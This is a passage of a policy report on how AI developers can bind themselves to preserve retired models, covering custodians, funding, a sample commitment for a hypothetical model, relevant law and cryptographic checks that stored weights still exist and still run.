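The FAQs also told owners that nobody could run Moxie's services locally. Within weeks, the team released software that ran them locally. Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release* explained how to run the robot from home, but owners first had to install a final update before Embodied switched off its servers, which it would do by 30 January. A Moxie that missed the update would stop working for good. Embodied offered no support, security patches or warranty, and sent owners with questions to a Reddit forum.

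This handover let owners keep the system running if they heard about it in time and could follow the instructions, but it left maintenance to volunteers. It also depended on staff finishing the work after the funding had collapsed. If Embodied had written the software a year earlier and set aside money for a few months of server costs in a separate account, far more families could have made the switch. Heron's developer can prepare by finishing the archive and testing a handover while it still has money.

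### Acquisition

The legal form of an acquisition can determine whether a developer's promises survive it. If another company buys the developer's shares, the developer's contracts normally stay in force, but the buyer controls all decisions about voluntary promises. If the buyer purchases only selected assets, it can acquire the model weights without taking on the promises.

Anthropic's promise to keep model weights is guaranteed only for "the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". If Anthropic merged into a larger company and ceased to exist, the promise could expire even though the weights' new owner had more money. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi objected that this wording ties the models' fate to the company's. He proposed that Anthropic also commit to finding others to take over the weights and keep them until they are safe to release.

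Anthropic has promised to keep model weights for as long as it exists, and its constitution pledges to try to keep them after that. Neither commitment names a successor custodian or a fund. If developers fail at a rate of 5.8% a year, a promise limited to the developer's lifetime has an 18% chance of still binding anyone after thirty years. That chance rises to 79% if a named successor has a 90% chance of taking over successfully and then a 1% chance of failing each year.

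A buyer can also change who gets access to a model without changing its weights. An acquisition can threaten users even when the model's developer stays independent. After SpaceX bought Cursor, for example, OpenAI planned to stop supplying Cursor, though it later reversed that plan.

#### Three million models in one place

Open-weight models depend less on their developers, but many people download them from the same website, Hugging Face, which hosts more than 3 million models and has more than 18 million users. Huang (2026) announced in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* on 3 September 2026 that NVIDIA had agreed to buy the website's owner for $12.93 billion.

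Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, promised that Hugging Face would stay open to models from every developer and that users would not need NVIDIA's chips. In his announcement, he did not promise to keep any model for any length of time. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) notes that rival chip makers may still become less willing to rely on the site.

NVIDIA expects to complete its purchase of Hugging Face in the first half of 2027. NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* cites two unnamed people who say US Justice Department officials have asked whether the purchase would give NVIDIA control of a fundamental distribution point for AI. NVIDIA has warned investors that government restrictions could harm the platform, according to TechRadar's *'The planets aligned'*.

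Relying on any single repository is risky, whoever owns it. After the purchase, someone who keeps the only copy of a model on Hugging Face and runs it on NVIDIA chips would depend on one company for both storage and hardware. NVIDIA won't necessarily delete old models, though, and its money may make the site more reliable.

Keeping a second copy of a 2 TB model in archive storage at another company costs about $24 a year. Copying the whole site might also be affordable. If its models average 10 GB, they fill 30,000 TB, which would cost about $360,000 a year to store this way. That is less than the cost of running two models the size of heron-mini, although retrieving the files would cost extra.

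### New leaders and new policies

A promise can also fail while the developer is solvent and independent. A new chief executive who sees no value in old models could move the archive's engineer to other work and let the restoration tests lapse without announcing either change, and years could pass before anyone noticed.

A body outside ordinary management could make this harder. Anthropic has one for other purposes, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints directors to its board. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust new powers over safety reports, including the right to receive regular briefings and to approve the company's choice of outside reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). A developer could give a similar body a yearly report on stored weights and a veto over deleting them. The veto would protect the weights from a careless manager, but the board could still abolish the arrangement later.

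Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles the risks of increasingly capable models, is an example of a developer openly changing a voluntary pledge. The first version, published in September 2023, committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with what it called a comprehensive rewrite.

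The new version dropped the pledge to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive explained the change partly by saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In April Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought it appropriate. This is much weaker than the pledge, since a company can pause without any policy.

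Anthropic made the change openly. It keeps the old versions online with a record of what it altered, and it calls the policy a living document. The policy has had eight versions in less than three years, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes itself as a "voluntary framework". A careful reader could have expected revisions, but people who had relied on the pledge to pause had no vote on whether to keep it.

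The rewrite is only weak evidence that Anthropic would abandon its promise to keep weights. A developer that pauses could lose billions of dollars and its market position, while storing a model costs less than most employees' laptops. The rewrite is more worrying for promises of access, because running the models ties up scarce chips, and a manager could use the same argument about competitors to end the service.

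A developer can protect a promise from later policy changes only by giving up the power to change it unilaterally. It could sign a contract with a custodian that already holds a copy of the model, so that the custodian keeps its rights even if the developer edits the policy on its website.

### Who could take over

A developer can appoint a successor custodian in several ways, and they differ mainly in how much the custodian can do without the developer's help.

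| Custodian | When it takes over | Legal powers | Security burden | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software escrow | When the developer stops supporting the model or paying for storage | Releases a copy to named licensees | One more site with a copy that nobody runs | Yearly fees from the developer or customers |
| Purpose trust or foundation | At retirement, or when the developer fails | Owns a copy, hires staff and can sue | Low for storage, high if it runs the model | An endowment |
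| Public archive | At retirement or on a fixed date | Keeps the files and admits readers on agreed terms | Guarding trade secrets and possibly dangerous files | Public money, usually voted each year |
| Industry consortium | When a member fails or leaves | Whatever the members' agreement allows | Copies at several rivals | Members' dues |

Software escrow is the most familiar option for companies. A developer deposits its source code with an independent agent, who releases it to customers if the developer stops maintaining the product. Heron's developer could deposit the complete archive for heron-2 in the same way. If the developer goes bankrupt and a trustee rejects the contract, US law generally lets a licensee keep its rights to the intellectual property and to a related escrow agreement. This protection covers trade secrets, which probably include secret weights.

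Release from escrow should depend on a specific failure by the developer, such as not paying the storage bill or not passing a restoration test. US courts often refuse to enforce a clause triggered only by a company's bankruptcy filing. Escrow mainly suits large customers, because the agent only hands over files. A bank with its own engineers could use them, but someone who misses talking to heron-2 could not.

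A purpose trust can do more because its trustees serve an aim, such as keeping heron-2 runnable, rather than particular people. It can own a copy of the weights, a licence to run them and the endowment. Since a model can't go to court, the trust document has to name someone who can sue the trustees if they neglect their duties. The founders also have to choose carefully where to set up the trust. The Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most US states have adopted in some form, limits non-charitable purpose trusts to 21 years, though some states allow them to last forever. A charity that keeps models for research avoids this limit.

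Anima Labs' proposed foundation would be a custodian of this kind. It could store encrypted weights cheaply, but once it ran a model, it would need guards, security engineers and someone on call at night. A small charity would struggle to keep out thieves who worry even the largest developers. If it ran the models in a developer's data centre instead, it would need another place to run them if that developer failed.

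A national library or archive may outlast any company. The Library of Congress has existed since 1800, although British troops burned its first collection in 1814. Laws that require publishers to deposit books generally don't cover secret model weights, so the developer would have to sign a separate agreement. The library could keep an encrypted copy for decades without holding the key. It would be a poor choice for daily access, because its budget depends on politicians and its staff have other collections to look after. A public archive also offers little protection if its own government orders the weights deleted.

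In a consortium, developers would hold encrypted copies of each other's models. Libraries and academic publishers already do something similar through CLOCKSS, which stores journals at libraries around the world and makes a journal free to everyone if no publisher still offers it. If ten developers each stored fifty models at $600 a year per model, the archive would cost $300,000 a year, or $30,000 per member. If three members failed, the other seven would pay about $43,000 each.

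Rivals would want strong guarantees that nobody could read their secrets, so outsiders should hold the shares of the decryption keys. A consortium is also exposed to industry-wide shocks. A collapse in AI investment might bankrupt several members in the same year, just when the archive most depended on them.

Publishing the weights is a possible last resort if every custodian fails. Janus of Anima Labs, quoted by thezvi, doubts that developers should publish all their models, partly because of trade secrets and partly because a model might not want strangers to have its weights. According to Janus, Claude Opus 3 preferred trustworthy stewards and wanted publication only if it had no other good option. The trade secrets will matter less as the technology ages. A custodian could therefore hold an instruction to publish the weights after twenty years if the model passes a safety test and nobody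 can keep the weights secure.

### What cryonics shows about perpetual care

Cryonics organisations freeze people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. These organisations face much the same problem as a custodian of retired models, because they must preserve something until an unknown date for people who can't complain.

The early record of cryonics organizations is terrible. In the 1970s Robert Nelson, who ran the Cryonics Society of California, kept bodies in an underground vault at a cemetery in Chatsworth, Los Angeles. He relied largely on continuing payments from relatives to buy liquid nitrogen and repair the equipment. Some relatives stopped paying, the equipment failed and the bodies thawed. Nelson did not tell all the families, and the public did not learn what had happened until 1979.

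Alcor, founded in 1972, requires members to arrange the full price in advance, usually through life insurance. In 1997 it created a separate trust to hold the money for long-term care and better protect that money from Alcor's other debts. The trust has lasted nearly thirty years. Alcor has had to raise its minimum price over time, as expected of any fund that must forecast costs over decades.

The Chatsworth vault depended on yearly payments, a single custodian and that custodian's honesty. A promise to serve heron-2 from current revenue, with one copy and no outside checks, would have all three weaknesses. Software escrow with yearly fees could also fail if customers stopped paying. A trust with its own endowment comes closest to Alcor's arrangement. A library or consortium would be safer with some money of its own than with only yearly budgets or dues.

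Some frozen bodies have lasted partly because people had a personal stake in preserving them. James Bedford, frozen in 1967, is the only person frozen before 1973 who is still preserved. His family kept paying for his care and moved him between several custodians until Alcor took over his care in the 1980s, long before it had the trust. Alcor's leaders tend to be members who expect to depend on the same care, which gives them a strong reason to protect the fund. Heron-2's trustees would have no such stake, so a founder should give some board seats to people who care about the model, such as researchers who study it and former users.

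Weights are easier to preserve than bodies in one important respect, because a custodian can copy them. If Nelson's vault had held the weights of nine models, a custodian could have restored all nine from copies in a second vault.

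## Writing a commitment and checking that it is kept

A trust that holds a copy of heron-2 and the money to run it still needs instructions. Drafters can test each clause by asking whether an outsider could tell, on any given day, if the developer is complying with that clause.

### The clauses

| Clause | Vague wording | Checkable wording |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | "Our major models" | "Every snapshot that customers could call by name after 1 January 2026" |
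| Which promise | "We will keep Heron alive" | "We will store the files listed in Annex A" |
| For whom | "The community" | "Anyone who used the snapshot in the 90 days before retirement" |
| How long | "For the long term" | "Until 31 December 2045" |
| Notice | "Reasonable notice" | "An e-mail to every active account at least 180 days before" |
| Exceptions | "Unless circumstances change" | "If two of the three reviewers named below find one of these dangers" |
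| Recovery time | "As soon as possible" | "Within 30 days of the first failed request" |
| Funding | "The necessary resources" | "$2 million, paid to the trust before retirement" |
| Successor | "We will look for a suitable home" | "The trust, which already holds a copy and a licence" |
| Public reporting | "We will be transparent" | "All test results, including failures, by 31 March each year" |
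| Amendment | "We may update this policy" | "We can shorten a period only with the trust's written consent" |
| Remedy | "We take this commitment seriously" | "A refund for every day without access" |

If the amendment clause lets the developer change the text whenever it likes, the other eleven clauses only describe the developer's current plans.

The "for whom" part of a commitment is hardest to write when the developer hopes to benefit the model itself. In *Model weight preservation*, an essay on the blog Meditations on Digital Minds, the author doubts that storing weights would help a model survive. He imagines someone keeping his DNA and later using it to create people who lead flourishing lives, and he thinks he would not survive as one of them. He grants that weights encode a model's psychology, whereas DNA doesn't encode a person's, but he argues that a distant double with his psychology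 as well as his genes wouldn't be him either.

The essay suggests asking models about this in their pre-retirement interviews. In conversations with the author, instances of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 said they would rather have their weights modified than preserved exactly. A few conversations with one person are weak evidence, but they show that a clause written for the model may differ from one written for researchers, who need every weight unchanged. A developer can satisfy both by keeping the original and modifying only a copy.

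Exceptions need the most careful drafting. To keep a safety exception narrow, the text should list the dangers that count and name judges who gain nothing from a shutdown. The essay calls Häggström's worry about keeping dangerous weights fairly compelling. It considers the reply that an absolute promise might make it easier to strike deals with misaligned AI systems, but argues that nobody would believe such a promise and that one with safety exceptions would be more credible. This seems right, because most people would expect a company to break an absolute promise if that would prevent a catastrophe, and would then wonder when else it might break it.

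Anthropic's promise to keep weights is fairly clear on three of the twelve questions: which models it covers, what is promised and for how long. It includes no outside check or remedy. A short promise that a developer keeps is still better than a long one it breaks, and Anthropic itself calls this one a small, low-cost first step.

### A specimen for heron-2

Suppose Heron's developer ("the company") publishes this commitment on 1 January 2028, six months before it retires heron-2 from ordinary service. "The trust" is an independent charity that keeps old models for research.

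> 1. *Model.* This commitment covers the snapshot heron-2 and every file listed in Annex A, which also gives the archive's fingerprint.
> 2. *Preservation.* The trust will keep three encrypted copies, in three countries, until 1 July 2058.
> 3. *Runnability and fidelity.* Until 1 July 2048, the trust will be able to get heron-2 running within 90 days on hardware it can buy or rent at the time. Its token probabilities will differ from the recorded ones by at most 0.005 on average in every category of the test set.
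> 4. *Access.* Until 1 July 2031, any adult can use heron-2 every day at the published price. From then until 1 July 2038, researchers vetted by the trust can use it for one week every six months.
> 5. *Maintenance.* Until 1 July 2031, the company will fix security faults and keep the filters and search tool working. The filters will block at most 1% of the harmless requests in the test set. After that date, heron-2 will run only on machines without an internet connection.
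> 6. *Notice.* The company will e-mail every account that used heron-2 in the previous year at least 180 days before retirement and before each end date in clause 4. Users can download their conversations and stored memory until 90 days after public access ends.
> 7. *Recovery.* If public access stops, the company will restore it within 30 days. If the company fails, the trust will restore it through another host within a further 90 days. The trust will replace a lost or damaged copy within 30 days.
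> 8. *Exceptions.* The company or the trust can stop heron-2 at once if the law requires it, or if heron-2 could help someone cause mass casualties or disable essential services. Whoever stops it will publish the reason within seven days, unless the law forbids this. Within 90 days, the three reviewers named in Annex B will decide by majority whether and how heron-2 returns, subject to any legal order. Only a unanimous decision by the reviewers or a final court order can permit deletion. Cost is never a reason. Such a stop pauses the time limits in clause 7 and extends public access by the length of the stop, up to one year.
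> 9. *Funding.* The company will pay the trust $4.5 million before 1 July 2028. The trust will receive users' fees and pay the company $1,700 for each day of public access. If heron-2 no longer exists, the trust will spend what remains on other retired models.
> 10. *Successor.* The company gives the trust a permanent licence to run, copy and adapt heron-2, and to hire others to do so. If the trust closes, the national library named in Annex B will take over clause 2 and the remaining money.
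> 11. *Reporting.* The trust will publish a proof of storage every month. By 31 March each year it will publish its accounts, all test results, the number of researchers it turned away and every use of clause 8.
> 12. *Amendment.* The company and the trust can together lengthen any period. They can shorten one only if all three reviewers agree after a 90-day public consultation.
> 13. *Remedy.* This commitment forms part of the company's contract with the trust and with every paying user, and overrides any conflicting term. Users can reclaim fees for days without access. The trust can ask a court to enforce any clause.

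The periods differ because the costs differ. The table uses the prices from earlier sections, plus an illustrative $20,000 for an auditor at each restoration test.

| Promise | Lasts | Cost | What the money buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation | 30 years | $0.25 million | Three copies and one engineer-week a year |
| Runnability | 20 years | $1.46 million | A reference implementation, two ports and 13 restoration tests |
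| Public access and maintenance | 3 years | $1.86 million | 16 accelerators and half an engineer's time |
| Research access | The next 7 years | $0.35 million | Two weeks of chips and one engineer-month a year |
| Total | | $3.9 million | |

The $4.5 million fund leaves a margin of about 15% even if its investments only keep pace with inflation. Preservation lasts longest because it costs only about $8,300 a year. The twenty-year figure for runnability assumes that the original chips have at least four years of support left in 2028 and that each of two ports lasts eight years.

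Users who are attached to heron-2 will like the three-year limit least. Each further year of public access would cost $620,000, about 75 times as much as a year of storage. If users' fees cover this, the company and the trust can extend access under clause 12. Researchers get ten years of access, which gives them time to recheck a result that has since been included in medical guidelines. Once public access ends, heron-2 runs offline for a few vetted people, so nobody has to keep its search tool or security patches up to date.

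Judging by past migrations, many customers would probably miss the deadline even with 180 days' notice, so the company has to e-mail them instead of just updating a web page. The 30-day recovery limit is longer than the Fable 5 suspension of 2026. The $1,700 a day is roughly what public access costs to provide, so the company saves nothing by ending it early.

#### A dangerous model

In March 2030 a researcher finds that heron-2 can help a beginner make a biological weapon. The company switches it off within the hour and publishes a short notice without the details that week. The reviewers have until June to decide what happens next. They could bring heron-2 back with a new filter, limit it to vetted researchers on an offline machine, or keep it in storage. If all three reviewers conclude that even encrypted copies are too dangerous, they can tell the key-holders to destroy enough key shares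 to make the copies unreadable. The company has kept its promise in each case. It also loses the $1,700 a day while heron-2 is off, so it has no financial reason to exaggerate a danger.

#### A bankruptcy

If the company goes bankrupt in 2029, its creditors can sell its copy of heron-2. The trust already has three other copies, a licence and the money. These should be safe from creditors if the company was solvent when it handed them over. Because the trust pays for public access by the day, it loses no prepaid service. It hires another host and restores public access to heron-2 within four months.

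This specimen protects user memory poorly, because the company holds it and users who have not downloaded theirs could lose it in the bankruptcy. The trust could keep encrypted backups for users who agree, though some people would not want a charity to hold their private conversations.

#### A court order

Suppose that in 2034 a court rules that the company trained heron-2 on stolen data and orders every copy destroyed. No private contract can override that order. Clause 8 only prevents deletion before the order is final, which gives the trust time to appeal or to propose sealed storage to the court instead. If the appeal fails, the trust deletes heron-2 and spends its remaining money on other models. The court could hold the trustees in contempt if they used copies in other countries to evade its order.

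A temporary order is easier to handle. If a government suspends heron-2 for three months in 2030, public access resumes afterwards and ends three months later than planned.

### What makes a promise binding

A company may have only its reputation as a reason to keep a promise on its website. Reputation can be a strong motive for a company that wants customers to trust its next product, but a much weaker one for a company that is closing down. Regulators can act against companies that deceive consumers, but they would struggle to prove deception if a company made the promise sincerely and later changed its mind.

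A contract is stronger if its terms are specific and the other party can afford to enforce them. Many terms of service allow a company to end a service whenever it likes, so clause 13 overrides conflicting terms. Courts may be reluctant to order a company to run a service for years and may award money instead. One subscriber's losses would rarely justify a lawsuit. A trust with its own copy can keep heron-2 running during a dispute over money.

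Consumer law can protect users whatever the contract says. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019) covers contracts under which traders supply digital services to consumers. If a trader wants to change a continuing service more than is necessary to keep it in line with the contract, the contract must allow the change and give a valid reason. The trader must also tell the consumer clearly, and the consumer can usually leave without charge if the change harms them more than slightly. The right to leave helps someone who wants to stop paying after a developer replaces heron-2, but not an attached user who wants to keep using it. The directive doesn't protect businesses or universities, and it doesn't oblige a trader to offer a new contract when a monthly subscription ends.

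#### Five years of security updates in Europe

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) comes closest to setting a legal minimum lifetime. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers of software and connected devices must handle security vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected period of use if that is shorter. They must state at the time of purchase the month and year when this support ends. Each security update must stay available for at least ten years after its release.

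The act covers remote services only if the manufacturer is responsible for them and the product needs them for one of its functions. It would cover a phone app that relies on its developer's own servers, and a robot like Moxie. It probably would not cover a chatbot that people use only through a website. Whether it covers downloadable weights is less clear, because it defines software as computer code, and weights are numbers.

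Even where the act applies, it requires five years of security work but doesn't require the manufacturer to keep the same model for that time. A manufacturer can limit its security fixes to the newest version of a software product if users of older versions can switch without paying for it or for changes to their equipment. That would improve security, but anyone attached to an old version would be worse off. The act doesn't require manufacturers to keep public archives of old software, but it lets them do so if they warn users about the risks.

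A manufacturer that is closing down and can no longer comply must tell regulators and, as far as possible, users before it closes. The act sets no minimum notice, so Embodied's warning of a few days might have been enough. A bankrupt company also can't provide the rest of its five years of updates.

#### China's rules for companion chatbots

China's rules for human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, require a provider to tell users in advance that it is ending a service, or to publish a notice promptly if it cannot give advance notice (Article 20, translated into Japanese in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026). Article 16 lets users copy and delete their chat histories. A provider that discovers a major safety risk must act, for example by restricting functions or suspending the service, and must keep records.

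These rules apply only to services that imitate a person's character and offer continuing emotional interaction to the public in mainland China. They exclude customer service, work assistants, education and scientific research. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) concludes that the rules probably don't apply to providers based abroad.

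The rules set no minimum notice period, and they don't require anyone to preserve a model or say how long users can copy their chats after a service ends. Replacing the model but keeping the companion's name may not count as ending the service. A significant change caused by new technology requires a safety assessment, but the provider sends the report to the regulator. The rules also forbid services that flatter users into emotional dependence, so a Chinese provider could not safely promise to keep a companion's behaviour exactly the same.

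The penalties are small. If no other law sets a penalty, regulators can warn the provider and order it to correct the violation. If it refuses, or the case is serious, they can order it to stop the service and fine it up to 100,000 yuan, which Latham & Watkins put at about $15,000. That would pay for heron-2's chips for 13 days. An order to stop the service hardly deters a provider that is already shutting it down. The maximum fine doubles if the violation harms someone's life or health.

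None of these laws requires a developer to keep a model's weights, so a developer that wants to bind itself has to do so by contract.

### Proving that the files still exist

The public can't download heron-2 to see whether the trust still has it, because the weights are secret. Ateniese, Burns and colleagues (2007), in *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores*, showed how someone can check that a storage company still holds a file without retrieving it. A proof of retrievability goes further and shows that the whole file could be recovered. The trust could use a simple version:

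1. Before retirement, an auditor cuts the encrypted 2 TB archive into about 500 million blocks of 4,096 bytes. A program calculates a hash of each block, which is a checksum that nobody can practically forge. It then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until only one hash is left. The auditor publishes this 32-byte number as the archive's fingerprint.
2. Each month, a public program picks 460 blocks at random. It bases the choice on something that the trust can't predict, such as a lottery draw. Otherwise the trust could keep only the blocks it expected to need.
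3. The trust publishes those blocks, each with the 29 hashes that connect it to the fingerprint. This comes to about 2.3 MB.
4. Anyone can recalculate the hashes. If the trust has lost or altered a chosen block, the result will not match the fingerprint.

The published blocks are encrypted, so they reveal nothing useful about the weights. The method of Ateniese and colleagues sends less data, because the reply is small and stays the same size.

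If a share f of the blocks is missing and the program checks c blocks, the chance that every checked block is intact is (1 − f)^c. The chance of detecting the loss is therefore 1 − (1 − f)^c. With 1% missing and 460 blocks checked, this is 1 − 0.99^460, or about 99%.

| Share of blocks missing | Chance of detection in one month | Chance of detection in a year of monthly checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | Over 99.99% |
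| 0.1% | 37% | 99.6% |
| 0.01% | 4.5% | 42% |

The number of blocks to sample hardly depends on the size of the archive. A sample of 460 blocks works about as well for 2 TB as for 2 GB, for the same reason that a pollster doesn't need a bigger sample in a bigger country.

Small losses are harder to detect but can still be serious. A few missing blocks of weights might make little difference, but one missing block of the tokenizer could make heron-2 unusable. In *Robust Remote Data Checking*, Curtmola, Khan and Burns (2008) combine the random checks with error-correcting codes, which add spare data for repairing damage. With an ideal code, about 20 GB of spare data would let the trust rebuild the archive after losing up to 1% of its blocks. The monthly check would almost certainly catch a larger loss.

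A custodian could also claim to hold three copies while keeping only one. Curtmola, Khan and colleagues warn that storage servers can collude to do this, and propose a scheme that checks each copy separately. For heron-2, the auditor can encrypt each copy with a different key, so that a storage company without the keys couldn't turn one copy into another. The auditor can then register a fingerprint for each copy and challenge all three at once.

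### Showing that it is heron-2 and that it runs

A proof of retrievability shows only that someone still has the file behind the fingerprint. A company could register 2 TB of random numbers and prove for thirty years that it had kept them. The monthly proof would also succeed if the company had registered an earlier version of heron-2 by mistake. It would succeed, too, if the file was the right one but the trust had lost the decryption keys or nobody could build the software.

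An independent auditor has to confirm that the fingerprinted archive contains the model that customers used. Before heron-2 is retired, the auditor buys access to it through several ordinary accounts, so that the company can't easily send the requests to a special server. The auditor sends it test texts and records the token probabilities or, if the service hides them, a large sample of replies. The auditor then loads the archived model on a separate machine in the company's data centre and runs the same texts through it. If the results agree within the limits set for the archive, the auditor encrypts that archive, calculates its fingerprint and signs a public statement. The auditor leaves without a copy of the weights, so the check doesn't create another copy that could be stolen.

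None of the nine companies that Abraham and Bucknall scored lets outsiders make this kind of match. The trust should choose and pay the auditor, and the auditor should be free to publish a finding of failure without the company's approval.

Only a restoration test can show that heron-2 still runs. The trust picks one of the three copies at random and gives it to engineers who did not build the archive. The key-holders combine their shares, and the engineers build and run heron-2 using only the archived files and current hardware. They then run the archived acceptance test, and the trust publishes the results and the number of days the work took. If the engineers had to call a former employee, the trust should record a failure, because that person may not be reachable in 2045.

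| When | What the trust tests | Why then |
|---|---|---|
| Before July 2028 | The archive against the live service | The original is still running |
| Every year from 2029 to 2033 | One copy, chosen at random | The people who built the archive can still fill gaps |
| Every two years from 2035 to 2047 | One copy, chosen at random | Hardware and staff will keep changing |
| With each port | The old and new versions side by side | Mistakes are easiest to find while both run |
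| After a change of custodian | All three copies | Files or keys may go missing in the move |

The trust can schedule its two ports to coincide with the regular tests, so the total is the 13 tests in the budget. A change of custodian would add tests and use some of the margin.

Thirteen passes would not prove that the next test will succeed. An archive with a 20% chance of failing each test would still pass all thirteen about 5% of the time (0.8^13). The tests are useful mainly because they find faults while someone can still repair them. A trust with many models can also test a random sample of its archives. If 5 of its 50 archives are broken and it tests 10, it has about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one broken archive. If it finds one, it should test all the others.

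### A checklist for published commitments

Few commitments will do well on every question below. A poor answer to the third matters most, because it makes the rest of the promise optional.

1. Which exact snapshots and files does the commitment cover?
2. What is the end date for each of preservation, runnability, access, fidelity and maintenance?
3. Can the developer end the commitment by editing a web page?
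4. Who can invoke an exception, and would they save money by doing so?
5. If the developer closed tomorrow, who already has a copy, the keys, a licence and enough money?
6. Has anyone independent matched the archive to the model that customers used?
7. When did engineers last restore the model using only the archive, and where are the results?
8. Who can take action if the developer breaks the promise, and what would they get?
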